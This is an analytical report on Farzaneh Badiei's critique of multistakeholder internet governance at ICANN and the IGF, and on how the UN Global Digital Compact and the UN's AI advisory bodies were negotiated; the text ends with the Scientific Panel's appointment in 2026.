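# Farzaneh Badiei on the UN Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI Governance Bodies

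## Badiei's work and her view of multistakeholder governance

Farzaneh Badiei (also spelled Badii) is a researcher and advocate in internet governance, which concerns who makes the rules for the internet's shared systems and the services that run on them. She holds a doctorate in law from the University of Hamburg. Much of her work bears on a dispute over whether companies, engineers, academics and civil society should share in making those rules, or governments should make them after consulting everyone else. The dispute extended to AI in September 2024, when UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that provided for new UN bodies on AI.

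### Career and interests

Badiei has worked in several of the institutions involved. She spent 2011 to 2014 at the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that is open to anyone and makes no binding decisions, according to her Tech Policy Press profile. She was executive director of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, from 2017 to 2019, and later directed the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School, according to her profile at ISLC, a University of Milan research centre where she was a fellow. Her Internet Governance Project biography adds that in 2017 she chaired the Noncommercial Users Constituency, which represents civil society groups and individuals at ICANN. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the non-profit body that coordinates domain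 names.

In September 2021 she started Digital Medusa, a small advisory that offers research and advocacy. She wrote in its newsletter, excerpted on Reletter's page on *DigitalMedusa's Substack*, that she wanted to slow a trend of blaming "everything and anything" on the internet. She has also headed outreach and engagement at the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry consortium. Since April 2026 she has been a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

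Some of these roles give Badiei a stake in the debate. ICANN's non-commercial groups have a formal part in writing domain name policy and would probably lose it if governments took over the work, so as a former chair of one of them she has a reason to defend the arrangement. Her job with an industry consortium is also relevant, because companies have a seat at ICANN that they do not have at the UN. The Future of Free Speech and Digital Medusa both do advocacy. She worked at the IGF secretariat and has since written about the IGF's history, including years when she was on its staff. Her university posts give her no obvious stake.

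### Who proposes, who speaks and who decides

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all take part, in some forms as equals. Multilateral governance is rule-making by governments, which may consult others but make the decisions themselves. The difference is easiest to see in how three institutions would handle the same proposal, to require companies that sell domain names to suspend any name used for phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites.

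At ICANN, domain name companies, business users and non-commercial users all sit on the council that manages policy for domain endings such as .com and .org. Any of them can press the council to take up a proposal. A working group drawn from these groups drafts the text, and the public can comment. The council votes on the recommendations, and ICANN's board, where no government has a vote, accepts or rejects them. Governments advise the board through a committee, and the board must try to find a solution with them before it overrides their consensus advice. Some think even this gives governments too much influence. Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who directs the Internet Governance Project, objects to the committee's claim to special status over public policy and to the idea that a national government is just one more stakeholder.

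At the IGF, anybody can propose a session on phishing, and a student can speak at the same microphone as a minister. The session ends without a vote and binds no one. But a Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans the programme, and a UN under-secretary-general picks the group's members, as Badiei explains in her chapter for *Global Information Society Watch 2017*, a yearly volume from the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network.

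In the UN General Assembly, a member state would table the proposal as a draft resolution. States would negotiate the wording and adopt the resolution, usually by consensus and otherwise with one vote each. A domain name company or a digital rights group might speak at a consultation if states had agreed to invite it, but it could not table an amendment or vote. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, describes two ways outsiders can still influence the process. They can shape their own government's position, as Brazil's permanent multistakeholder committee has done since 2003, or use whatever channels a UN institution opens to them. It finds that governments and institutions apply both unevenly.

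*The crucial and contested global public good*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes ICANN as perhaps the most prominent multistakeholder body and rates multistakeholder governance as more transparent and accountable than intergovernmental governance. This is roughly the conventional case for the model. Badiei accepts a good deal of it but is much less sure that ICANN lives up to it.

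### What WSIS settled and what it left open

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many governments went in wanting to move authority over domain names away from ICANN, which then worked under a contract with the United States government, but they left ICANN in place. They agreed on a working definition of internet governance that included governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles", but did not settle what those roles were. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the IGF as a new forum for discussion by the second quarter of 2006. The Tunis text reserved authority over internet public policy to states and called for "enhanced cooperation" among them, without saying where it would happen. The United States gave up its oversight of ICANN in 2016, which removed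 one grievance, but the larger disagreement about roles continued into the summit's twenty-year review, which ended in December 2025. The IGF started with a mandate of only five years, so its staff had to persuade governments to keep it.

Badiei's 2017 chapter describes how the IGF secretariat enlisted national and regional forums that were modelled on the IGF but had formed on their own. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda held theirs in 2008, then met as a region to take East African views to that year's global meeting. The global IGF did not mention such activities in its first two years. The secretariat began enlisting the forums before the 2010 meeting, a few months ahead of the General Assembly's decision on the IGF's mandate, because their growth was evidence that the approach worked. Badiei adds that secretariat staff also had a personal motive, since the forums gave them occasions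 to travel, make speeches and be visible outside Geneva.

The local forums also benefited, because a listing on the IGF website gave them standing at home, particularly in developing countries, where a UN connection counts for a lot. In 2012 the secretariat, prompted by civil society groups, set minimum conditions for a listing. A forum had to be open, transparent and non-commercial, and at least three stakeholder groups had to take part from the start. Badiei reports that this led at least one forum, which she declines to name for confidentiality, to open its meetings. She was working at the secretariat at the time, so she was well placed to observe this but also had a stake in it.

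Badiei concludes that the IGF and the local forums "grant each other legitimacy", and that someone should measure how open the forums are in practice. Markus Kummer, who ran the IGF secretariat before 2011, is more positive about the forums in the same APC volume. He calls them a success story that brought the multistakeholder approach to countries whose governments were not used to consulting anyone. The growth in national events, from 23 in 2011 to more than 50 in 2017, partly supports him. But these counts do not show who ran the events, and the volume's preface warns of forums where one or two groups control the rest. Badiei was already asking in 2017 whether forums called multistakeholder worked that way in practice, and six years later she gave a harsh answer to the same question about ICANN.

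### "Multistakeholder theater"

In the CircleID essay *Internet Multistakeholder Model* (2023), Badiei uses "domain name system abuse" as her example. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Few people at ICANN dispute that using it for phishing or to spread malicious software is abuse, but they disagree about what else to include. Badiei writes that intellectual property owners almost always want to add infringements of their rights. She wants a narrow, technical definition, because a broad one would turn ICANN into a global police force that could silence a website by taking away its name. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #46 Strengthening MS collaboration on DNS Abuse* (2022), she had called ICANN's attempts at a definition futile and blamed the shortcomings of the multistakeholder model.

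In Badiei's account, intellectual property lawyers, commercial security companies and a public safety group within the governments' advisory committee urged registries, which operate endings such as .org, and registrars, which sell names to the public, to act on abuse. The registries and registrars held many meetings with the other stakeholders. The non-commercial side argued, unsuccessfully, that abuse had not risen even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used the internet more than ever, so ICANN had no new problem to solve. The registries and registrars then got approval from an ICANN council and negotiated changes to their contracts bilaterally with ICANN. Everybody else could comment on the resulting draft.

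The draft obliged the companies to take prompt, reasonable action to stop or disrupt abuse. It excluded website content, which ICANN's bylaws already put off limits, and covered spam only when it was used to deliver another kind of abuse. Badiei traced the wording on spam to a document by ICANN's closed committee of security experts, who had taken it from other initiatives. She suspected that the drafters had consulted few technical people directly. She expected the wording to produce too many reports, since people would flag spam that might carry an attack later. She preferred that ICANN clarify how it enforced the existing 2013 clause and rely on voluntary cooperation, as the industry had done against the Conficker computer worm in 2008.

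She concluded from this that ICANN was turning into "a trade association with multistakeholder theater," in which the companies decide and the other groups provide advice and an appearance of legitimacy.

The example supports only part of that charge. Two parties did negotiate the binding text, and the people who had argued against it could only respond during a comment period. But by Badiei's own account, the registries and registrars acted because lawyers, security firms and government representatives pushed them, and they ended up with new obligations. A trade association in control of the process is unlikely to have chosen that result. She concedes something close to this when she writes that multistakeholder pressure made the companies act. Her objection also mixes procedure with outcome, since she thought ICANN did not need to do anything. She gives no figures for her claim that abuse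 had not increased. It is also relevant that she had once chaired a non-commercial group and that the non-commercial side lost.

The contract changes took effect in the spring of 2024. Seven months later, CENTR's *DNS abuse discussions at ICANN81* (2024), a post from the association of European country-code registries, found "hope for the multistakeholder model" because groups largely absent from the earlier discussions had begun to raise the human rights of people who register domain names. CircleID's *Looking Ahead ICANN's Upcoming Policy on DNS Abuse Mitigation* describes the subject moving into ICANN's ordinary policy process, where non-commercial groups help to write the text. The exclusion Badiei described was therefore not permanent, but the companies' contracts came first, and any community policy now starts from them.

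Mueller, whose research group Badiei once ran, goes further than she does. He devoted a keynote in The Hague, published by the Internet Governance Project as *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), to whether "multistakeholder" stands for a real change in governance or is only a catchword. His answer, as quoted on his CircleID page, was "Multistakeholder does not describe a governance model. It never has." Badiei had not given up on the idea in 2023, when she faulted the contract negotiations for going against the spirit of the multistakeholder model.

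### States, sovereignty and speech

Badiei bases her criticism of governments on what happens to users. On a panel at IGF Greece's *"Splinternet" Virtual Event* in July 2022, the moderator asked what was breaking up the global internet, and she chose economic sanctions. She said governments impose them to punish other governments, often without thinking about the internet. Private companies then comply more strictly than the law demands, or do not bother to apply for a licence, and ordinary people lose service. She distinguished losing a website or platform from losing something like an IP address, the number that identifies a device or network, without which a person cannot be online at all. RIPE Labs' author page for Badiei lists her studies of the same problem in Afghanistan and Russia, and throughout this work she blames companies as well as states.

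Badiei is currently studying digital sovereignty, the claim that a state should control the data, infrastructure or online content within its reach. When The Future of Free Speech (2026) announced the project in April, she said she would study how "states and other powerful actors" use the idea to justify control over online speech. She does not seem to have published findings from it yet, so this is still a hypothesis. She has also made an economic argument, which Vota (2026) quotes in *Digital Sovereignty Won't Save Us From Internet Shutdowns*, "You can't have mandated markets and a decentralized system at the same time." The argument is that a government narrows the field to a few approved suppliers when it requires its agencies and companies to buy national technology.

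Iran is the strongest case for her view of speech. In *Iran's Case Should Put an End to Illusions About Digital Sovereignty*, Akbari (2026) describes a domestic network that is cheaper, faster and more reliable than the global internet, and much easier for the state to watch. Public services run on it, and the state compels banks and businesses to use it. The authorities could therefore cut the connection to the outside world during the January 2026 protests while keeping their own network.

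The argument is harder to extend to every government that talks about sovereignty. York and Galperin (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, note that European officials use the term for cloud computing, semiconductors and AI as well as platform regulation. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026), in *Time for governments to work towards digital sovereignty*, call digital sovereignty a precondition for democratic self-government, because most states run core public services on American technology. They propose standard terms in public procurement contracts, which seem unlikely to censor anyone. Badiei's point about mandated markets might apply to such a policy, depending on the terms, but her point about speech mostly would not.

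Badiei defends the multistakeholder model but attacks ICANN's version of it. These positions are compatible if she objects in both cases to control that gives the people affected no real say. She does not put it that way herself, but her writing is consistent with this reading. One of the groups she blamed for the pressure at ICANN represented governments, and her work on sanctions and sovereignty also covers private power. She does not suggest in the ICANN essay that states should take over.

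Other critics start from a similar complaint but propose the opposite remedy. Bot Populi's *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-Democratic Abyss* argues that the "equal footing" of multistakeholder processes is a false promise that hides who holds power, and that the resulting decisions cannot count as decisions by the governed. On that view, a captured ICANN is a reason to give elected governments more authority. Badiei can reply that many governments are not elected, and that Iran shows what a state can do with control of the network. That reply does not explain how to keep an industry from dominating a body that no government runs. Her 2023 essay leaves that problem open and ends by asking people to admit what ICANN has become and then decide whether they want it. In 2026 she said that her new project would also involve "imagining governance models that chart a different course",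 but she has yet to describe one.

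## The Global Digital Compact: her commentary, the negotiations and the opposing views

A search under both spellings of her name found no article, panel remark or submission by Badiei about the compact. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists written submissions up to April 2023, including those from Iran, Cuba, Google, the LEGO Group and the Chaos Computer Club, but none from Badiei or Digital Medusa. She may still have commented on a mailing list or from the floor of a meeting. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, where she has headed outreach, made a submission on 8 March 2024, but it gave the consortium's view and cannot be attributed to her.

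The defenders of multistakeholder governance in the negotiations were therefore others, mostly engineers, ICANN officials and digital rights groups. They were arguing over whether participants make decisions or only give advice, the same problem she had raised about ICANN.

### The forum that the UN dropped

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a bigger UN role in digital policy for years. In 2019 a high-level panel proposed several designs for that role, including one that spread the work across existing institutions. None caught on, according to William Drake of Columbia University in *The UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's transcript of a seminar he chaired that April. Guterres proposed the compact in 2021 and set out his aims for it in May 2023 in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023).

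The most disputed idea in the brief was a Digital Cooperation Forum. According to Drake, it would have covered any digital issue, largely duplicated the IGF's agenda, and sat at the centre of the UN's more specialised bodies. Governments would have run it from New York, whereas the IGF is based in Geneva and its community builds the programme from the bottom up.

The Advisory Network of the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC), a group of governments that promotes human rights online, objected to the new forum in its *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023). The advisers asked whether the forum would replace the IGF and, if so, what anyone would gain. They also disliked New York as the venue, arguing that delegations there tend to consist of general diplomats with little experience of multistakeholder governance and that the politics are harsher. More broadly, they said Guterres had treated the multistakeholder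 model of internet governance as if it did not exist.

That charge needs qualifying, because the brief did call for "multistakeholder digital cooperation". Bot Populi's *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise*, written from the opposite side of the debate, found an "unequivocal vision for global, multistakeholder action" in the same document. The critics were using "multistakeholder" in two senses. Guterres wanted companies and civil society to help carry out a programme that governments had agreed, while the Freedom Online Coalition's advisers wanted to keep the existing arrangement, in which these groups help to run the internet's shared systems.

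A second dispute was over who counted as a stakeholder. The brief described a "tripartite" forum of governments, companies and civil society, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, placed engineers within civil society. In ARIN's *The Global Digital Compact* (August 2023), the heads of ICANN and of two registries that hand out internet addresses replied that because the technical community develops and operates the internet, it should not be confused with groups that lobby over how people use it. They were partly defending their own position, since the three-way split would have made them share a place with human rights organisations whose priorities often differ from theirs.

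Mark Datysgeld, who sits on ICANN's policy council, thought they were right to react. But in CircleID's *What ICANN's Strong Stance on the UN's Global Digital Compact Says About...* (2023) he added that ICANN itself sometimes minimises technical considerations in favour of political ones. Badiei had a similar suspicion about the clause on spam in ICANN's contracts. The two disagree about the contract amendments as a whole, which Datysgeld cites as an encouraging example of ICANN doing its core job and Badiei as evidence of "multistakeholder theater".

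The drafters had dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum by the time the first full draft appeared. Stakeholders had strongly opposed it, and ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) treats its removal as proof that the drafters had heard them. Stakeholders probably deserve some of the credit, but governments also disliked the idea of a new body, and they were the ones with the power to refuse it. Nigel Hickson, a British official, told the Columbia seminar that a new mechanism in New York would be wrong.

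### From zero draft to adopted text

Sweden and Rwanda led the negotiations, and Zambia later replaced Rwanda. The lead countries published the "zero draft", the UN's name for a first negotiating text, on 1 April 2024. It was about twice as long as Hickson had expected and contained proposals on connectivity, data, human rights and AI.

It also provided for a new UN office in New York to coordinate digital work and for a high-level review of the compact every two years. Drake thought the review sounded much like the forum Guterres had just given up. Chris Buckridge, an ICANN board member, thought the draft equivocated by praising the IGF and the WSIS process while setting up structures alongside them. He worried that a second set of meetings would compete for funds and attention with the IGF, which had been scrounging for money for 20 years.

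Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications wanted the follow-up in Geneva for a different reason. Developing countries' small delegations already had to cover WSIS there, and a parallel process in New York would split their efforts. She noted that the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had also stressed the need to look to WSIS. On this point, some of the IGF's strongest supporters wanted much the same thing as many of the governments one might expect to oppose them.

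The wording on internet governance was harder to settle. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), Global Partners Digital asked the negotiators to use language that people already understood, by committing to an "open, global and interoperable" internet and to the multistakeholder model that underpins it. Participants disagreed about what the zero draft had conceded. ICANN said the draft recognised the technical community as a separate stakeholder. Byron Holland, who heads the registry for Canada's .ca domain, wrote in CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates* that recognition of the technical community's role in internet governance was "notably absent". Both could be right if the draft listed the technical community among the participants without giving it a role in internet governance.

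Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce raised a more basic problem with the zero draft: she could not tell who was promising what. In most UN documents "we" means the member states, but here it seemed to cover companies as well as governments. A company included in "we" would have taken on a commitment without having a vote on the text.

Changes to one paragraph on digital divides show what governments were bargaining over among themselves. In May, the first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) referred to the difficulties of "many countries" with pressing needs and limited resources. The second revision, dated 26 June, singled out developing countries and added that closing the divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", which in UN usage largely means money and technology. In the adopted text, the paragraph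 still singles out developing countries but no longer includes the sentence about means.

Holland describes a similar struggle over the IGF, in which some states worked hard to dilute references to it and often held back their positions until the last minute to wear down its supporters. On 22 September 2024, Russia proposed an amendment. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to take no action on it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact for the Future, with the compact annexed, without a vote. The margin is weak evidence of support for the IGF, because the motion was procedural and the amendment threatened the whole pact.

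The adopted text gave each camp something. According to ICANN's *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), the compact recognises that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It names the technical community and calls the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. But it also keeps "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from the 2005 Tunis summit that some governments have used ever since to argue for a larger role. Holland, who had feared worse, concluded that the technical community could accept the result.

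In *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, an Internet Society post, Gaballa (2024) describes the commitment as upholding each stakeholder's "respective roles and responsibilities". The phrase comes from WSIS, and the compact did not define the roles either, so a government that believes public policy belongs to states can sign the compact without giving up that view.

### What outsiders could do

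At an October 2023 session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Gill said that the process had "an intergovernmental bias in a sense with stakeholder input". Governments would negotiate the compact, and others could then make commitments under it.

Anyone could submit a paper on the Compact, and Germany held regional consultations with Kenya, Mexico and India as partners. Complaints began with the thematic sessions that the UN held between March and June 2023. On 24 May civil society groups wrote to Sweden and Rwanda, objecting that the UN had cut the sessions from six hours to three and had not explained how it chose speakers. They also said that states, UN agencies and companies were getting preference over human rights organisations, particularly in the session on human rights.

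The zero draft went to governments for discussion on 5 April 2024 and to everyone else on 24 April. Drake urged people to bring more than "three minute statements that don't connect to each other". DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, described a two-minute speaking limit.

Written comments allowed more detail. The Internet Society's *GDC Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) set the draft beside replacement wording and gave a reason for each change. One proposal said that connecting the people still offline would take investment from governments and civil society as well as companies, because they would be the hardest to reach. A sympathetic delegate could have copied this wording into an amendment, but someone first had to find such a delegate. Buckridge also complained that the consultations had left no strong record of what people had submitted or how it would affect the text.

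Access narrowed as the deadline approached. The Manushya Foundation (2024), a human rights group in Southeast Asia, was preparing comments on the third revision when a fourth came out on 27 August under a silence procedure. Under this procedure, only states can object, and the text stands if none does so by a set time. Holland wrote in the autumn that some revisions were still missing from the UN's page for the compact.

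This was multilateral governance with consultation, by the definitions WSIS veterans use. The consultation did have an effect. Esterhuysen, a critic of the New York process, said the negotiators had done "a fairly decent job" of using what people sent them, and the zero draft differed substantially from the earlier policy briefs. But outsiders depended on governments to adopt their suggestions, and Holland credits "hard-fought advocacy from key Member States" for the parts of the outcome he liked.

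### The case for letting governments lead

One group of critics, including the Global Digital Justice Forum, thought the compact left too much to companies. The Forum is a coalition of civil society organisations from the Global South with allies in the North, and its members include the Third World Network and the Transnational Institute. It circulated its *GDC submission* among partners, such as a federation of Argentine community radio stations, before sending it in. The Forum and its allies argue that multistakeholder forums favour large companies and that only governments can hold those companies to account.

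This reasoning is strong because a large platform can send specialists to every meeting for a decade, while a community radio station probably cannot send anyone. If a meeting works by consensus, the platform can block rules it dislikes. At meetings that make no rules, such as the IGF, it can improve its reputation by taking part without taking on new obligations. Unlike multistakeholder bodies, governments have the power to tax a company, fine it or break it up, although many do none of this.

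Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact Back-Sliding to a Failed Free Market Playbook* draws on past experience to object to the compact's reliance on mixed public and private finance, multistakeholder partnerships and philanthropy to help poorer countries. It cites 2023 research by GSMA, the mobile industry's association, which found that mobile broadband networks did not reach 5% of the world's population and that another 38% lived within reach of a network but did not use it. Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20* also criticizes an "uncritical celebration of digital multistakeholderism" in the decade after WSIS, during which calls for accountability went unheard.

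The broadband figures support the criticism of markets better than they support the remedy. People may stay offline because phones are too expensive, they lack the skills, or they find nothing useful in their language, and governments are partly responsible for all three. Esterhuysen described both market failure and public-sector failure. The Internet Society credits private companies with connecting two-thirds of the world's population.

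Some people who value the IGF supported the critics on corporate accountability. Esterhuysen, a former chair of the IGF's advisory group, said the zero draft called on companies to behave well when everyone knew that they did not, and offered few checks. Suto replied that the UN had never been effective at regulating private actors. She said it could set norms that companies would accept, but that companies needed to be "at the table, writing those calls" for this to work. She meant this as a practical condition, but to the Forum's side it is close to a description of the problem, since companies would be drafting the standards for their own conduct.

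### The engineers' letter and the points in dispute

In July 2024 a group of engineers that included Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, published an open letter to Guterres. They warned that some of the proposals "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", according to Devex's *Who will control the internet*, and worried about the pace of the talks. In *Internet Governance*, which links to the letter, Carpenter praises the draft's emphasis on human rights but objects to a promise to help all member states develop "national data governance frameworks". He says such a framework might work directly against human rights in some countries.

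His fear is reasonable, but the example concerns data protection law, not running the internet. Governments have always made that law, and no ICANN or IGF process would have written it in their place. Esterhuysen had made the general point in April, when she said that people should examine whether the concepts of internet governance apply to all digital governance, not assume that they do. Separating internet governance from wider digital governance makes much of the quarrel easier to follow, and it is possible to agree with both sides. The engineers had in mind domain names, addresses and protocols, where shared management has worked for decades and a political takeover could do real damage. The Forum was thinking mainly of platforms, data and markets, where the alternative to government regulation is often no regulation.

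They disagree about whether equal seats produce equal influence. Badiei's account of ICANN supports the Forum's view, since non-commercial groups had seats there and companies still negotiated the contracts without them. But moving the work to governments does not remove the companies. Buckridge expected a New York process to favour state delegations and the large, professional organisations with offices in the city. The civil society letter of May 2023 complained that companies were getting preference in a process that governments controlled. Companies can also lobby ministries at home, where others may have no chance to speak. Equal votes do not make governments equally influential either. Developing countries are the majority of the UN's members, yet the sentence about means of implementation was removed from the paragraph on digital divides.

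The other disagreement is about whether governments represent their citizens. The Forum's argument is strongest when an elected government faces a foreign company that nobody elected. It is much weaker for Iran, or for Syria and North Korea, which voted with Russia on the day the General Assembly adopted the pact. Civil society groups in the South also disagree about this. The Manushya Foundation called the compact "a love letter to authoritarian control", because it expected a stronger UN technology office to encourage censorship and surveillance. Nothing in the adopted text comes close to that, but several governments in the foundation's region censor the internet.

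Neither side has a good answer for people who live under an unaccountable government and depend on an unaccountable company. Giving their government a vote does not help them much, and a seat for "civil society" helps only if someone who shares their interests can afford to fill it.

### The IGF after the twenty-year review

Shortly before the compact was adopted, CircleID's *UN's Global Digital Compact* warned that it would sideline the IGF and shift decisions to governments. Holland expected the real confrontation to come at the twenty-year review of WSIS, where the IGF's mandate was at stake.

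Payne and McDonald (2026) report in *Twenty Years On, What WSIS+20 Means for International Digital Governance* that the review ended on 17 December 2025. According to WACC's *A strategic window for digital justice*, governments gave the IGF permanent status within the UN system. Its staff no longer have to persuade governments to renew its mandate. The fear that the compact would lead to the IGF's abolition or replacement has so far proved wrong.

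The danger that the IGF would be closed outright was probably never as great as the danger that governments would take their discussions to other forums. Hickson said in April 2024 that nobody, to his knowledge, was claiming the IGF was no longer useful. The critics who raised the alarm could still say, with some justification, that the IGF survived because of them, since the Digital Cooperation Forum was a real proposal and disappeared after they objected.

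That second danger remains. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* argues that "permanence has not translated into authority", because governments now use security laws, trade agreements and international law to make rules that affect the internet, and use the IGF for dialogue and legitimacy. The description seems fair, but the IGF never had authority in the first place. The compact's new coordinating office and reviews could still draw money and senior officials away from it, as Buckridge predicted, and permanent status does not ensure that ministers attend.

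## The UN's AI bodies: who chooses, who speaks and who decides

The compact left the internet's existing institutions largely as they were but provided for new AI institutions, because the UN had nothing like ICANN or the IGF in that field. In the adopted text on the United Nations website, governments promise "the full and equal representation of all countries" and "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". The UN's later decisions on AI have mostly kept this distinction between representation for countries and participation for everyone else.

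Guterres formed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, in October 2023. The compact later provided for the Scientific Panel, 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI each year, and the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and other stakeholders. None of the three can bind a government or a company.

As with the compact, searches found no comment by Badiei on these bodies, whether on the Advisory Body's 2023 interim report, the 2025 negotiations or the July 2026 meeting in Geneva. She did not sign the April 2025 civil society letter on the draft resolution.

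### The High-Level Advisory Body

The United Nations picked the members of its High-level Advisory Body on AI from more than 2,000 nominations and included people from governments, companies and civil society. Members served in a personal capacity, so none could speak for a ministry, company or campaign group. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is by its own description "a majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. The body advised Guterres, who did not have to follow its advice.

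Its interim report came out on 21 December 2023. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the central proposal was a list of seven functions for international governance, such as scanning for new risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent. Tech Policy Press quotes the members' warning that AI governance in many countries "can amount to self-policing" by the people who develop and use the systems.

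The final report followed on 19 September 2024. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) found it less ambitious than the interim report, which had started with what AI governance needed to do and then proposed institutions to do it. The final report concentrated on filling gaps between existing institutions. Global Partners Digital also disliked the plan to put most of the new work under one office, probably in New York. It argued that the UN's scattered forums all have trouble involving outsiders, but together they give outsiders several places to try to take part.

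Governments adopted the compact three days later. It committed them to a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" and to a Global Dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The Advisory Body had recommended both in some form. It had also recommended a global fund for AI, but governments only asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account.

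Governments could not have studied the report and then written the compact in three days. A commentary from CEPA, an American think tank that works on European policy, complained that the core proposals "mysteriously appeared" in the draft compact while the experts were still debating them, and called this a backroom power grab. Guterres had both proposed the compact and convened the experts, which helps explain the overlap. The overlap still weakens any claim that governments were acting on finished, independent advice. "Power grab" is an exaggeration, because member states could have struck out either body, and they did cut the fund down.

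### Six versions of a resolution

The compact left the details to a later resolution, which states would settle "through an intergovernmental process and consultations with other relevant stakeholders". Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. In February 2025 they circulated a paper on points of agreement. In their covering letter, which the United Nations published, they explained that they had based the paper on member states' submissions while "considering" a consultation with everybody else. According to Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, outsiders were invited twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

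Successive drafts kept changing who would choose the experts and whether the Dialogue would lead to a text negotiated by governments.

| Version (2025) | Choosing the experts | What follows from the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee | A co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | An independent committee of 20 appoints 40 experts | A summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
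| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; the Assembly appoints them | A summary, and a chapter on AI in the compact's review |
| Revision 3, June | As before, but the list is no longer "closed" | A summary, and a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As before, with no special weight for governments' nominees | A summary, and a declaration that states negotiate and others may endorse |
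| Final text, 26 August | As before, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees | A summary, and "common understandings" that states agree in consultations |

The zero draft alarmed civil society groups. It would have had the 20 experts run the Panel's work and the elected committee contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy. Seven organisations and three researchers objected in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) that nobody had explained what contributing meant, and that the committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. They also wanted the Dialogue to feed into the IGF and avoid negotiated outcomes. They asked for it to be held in Geneva because activists from developing countries would face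 risks in New York.

Revision 1 addressed some of this. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) welcomed the draft's independent appointment committee and what it considered a fully multistakeholder Dialogue. That praise seems generous. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, states would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would have named the other ten, so no company, university or civil society group would have chosen anyone. The same draft would have set up a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year and give input to the Panel.

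Global Partners Digital called revision 2 "a clear regression". The revision dropped the committee, and Global Partners Digital read the new text as limiting stakeholders to a single plenary segment. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that the revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. But CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that it also dropped the Plenary on AI, which removed one channel through which governments could have put pressure on the experts. And if "closed list" meant that the Assembly had to accept or reject all 40 names together, states would have had little room to bargain over places. Revision 2 probably benefited the Secretary-General most.

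The G77 and China disliked the same draft for a different reason. They told the other negotiators they could not support it and asked for arrangements that put member states first and helped developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

The last two drafts tightened the rules on experts. Revision 3 made disclosure compulsory and excluded UN employees. Revision 4 dropped the special consideration for governments' nominees and would have let companies and civil society groups endorse a declaration once states had negotiated it. The final text kept neither of revision 4's changes. It restored "due consideration to nominations from Member States" and left out the "other nominations" that revisions 2 and 3 had mentioned alongside them.

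The General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs. Both bodies' remits exclude military AI. Global Partners Digital objected to this limit during the talks because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses.

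### The Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three parts of the UN system reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads. Guterres then recommended 40 names. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

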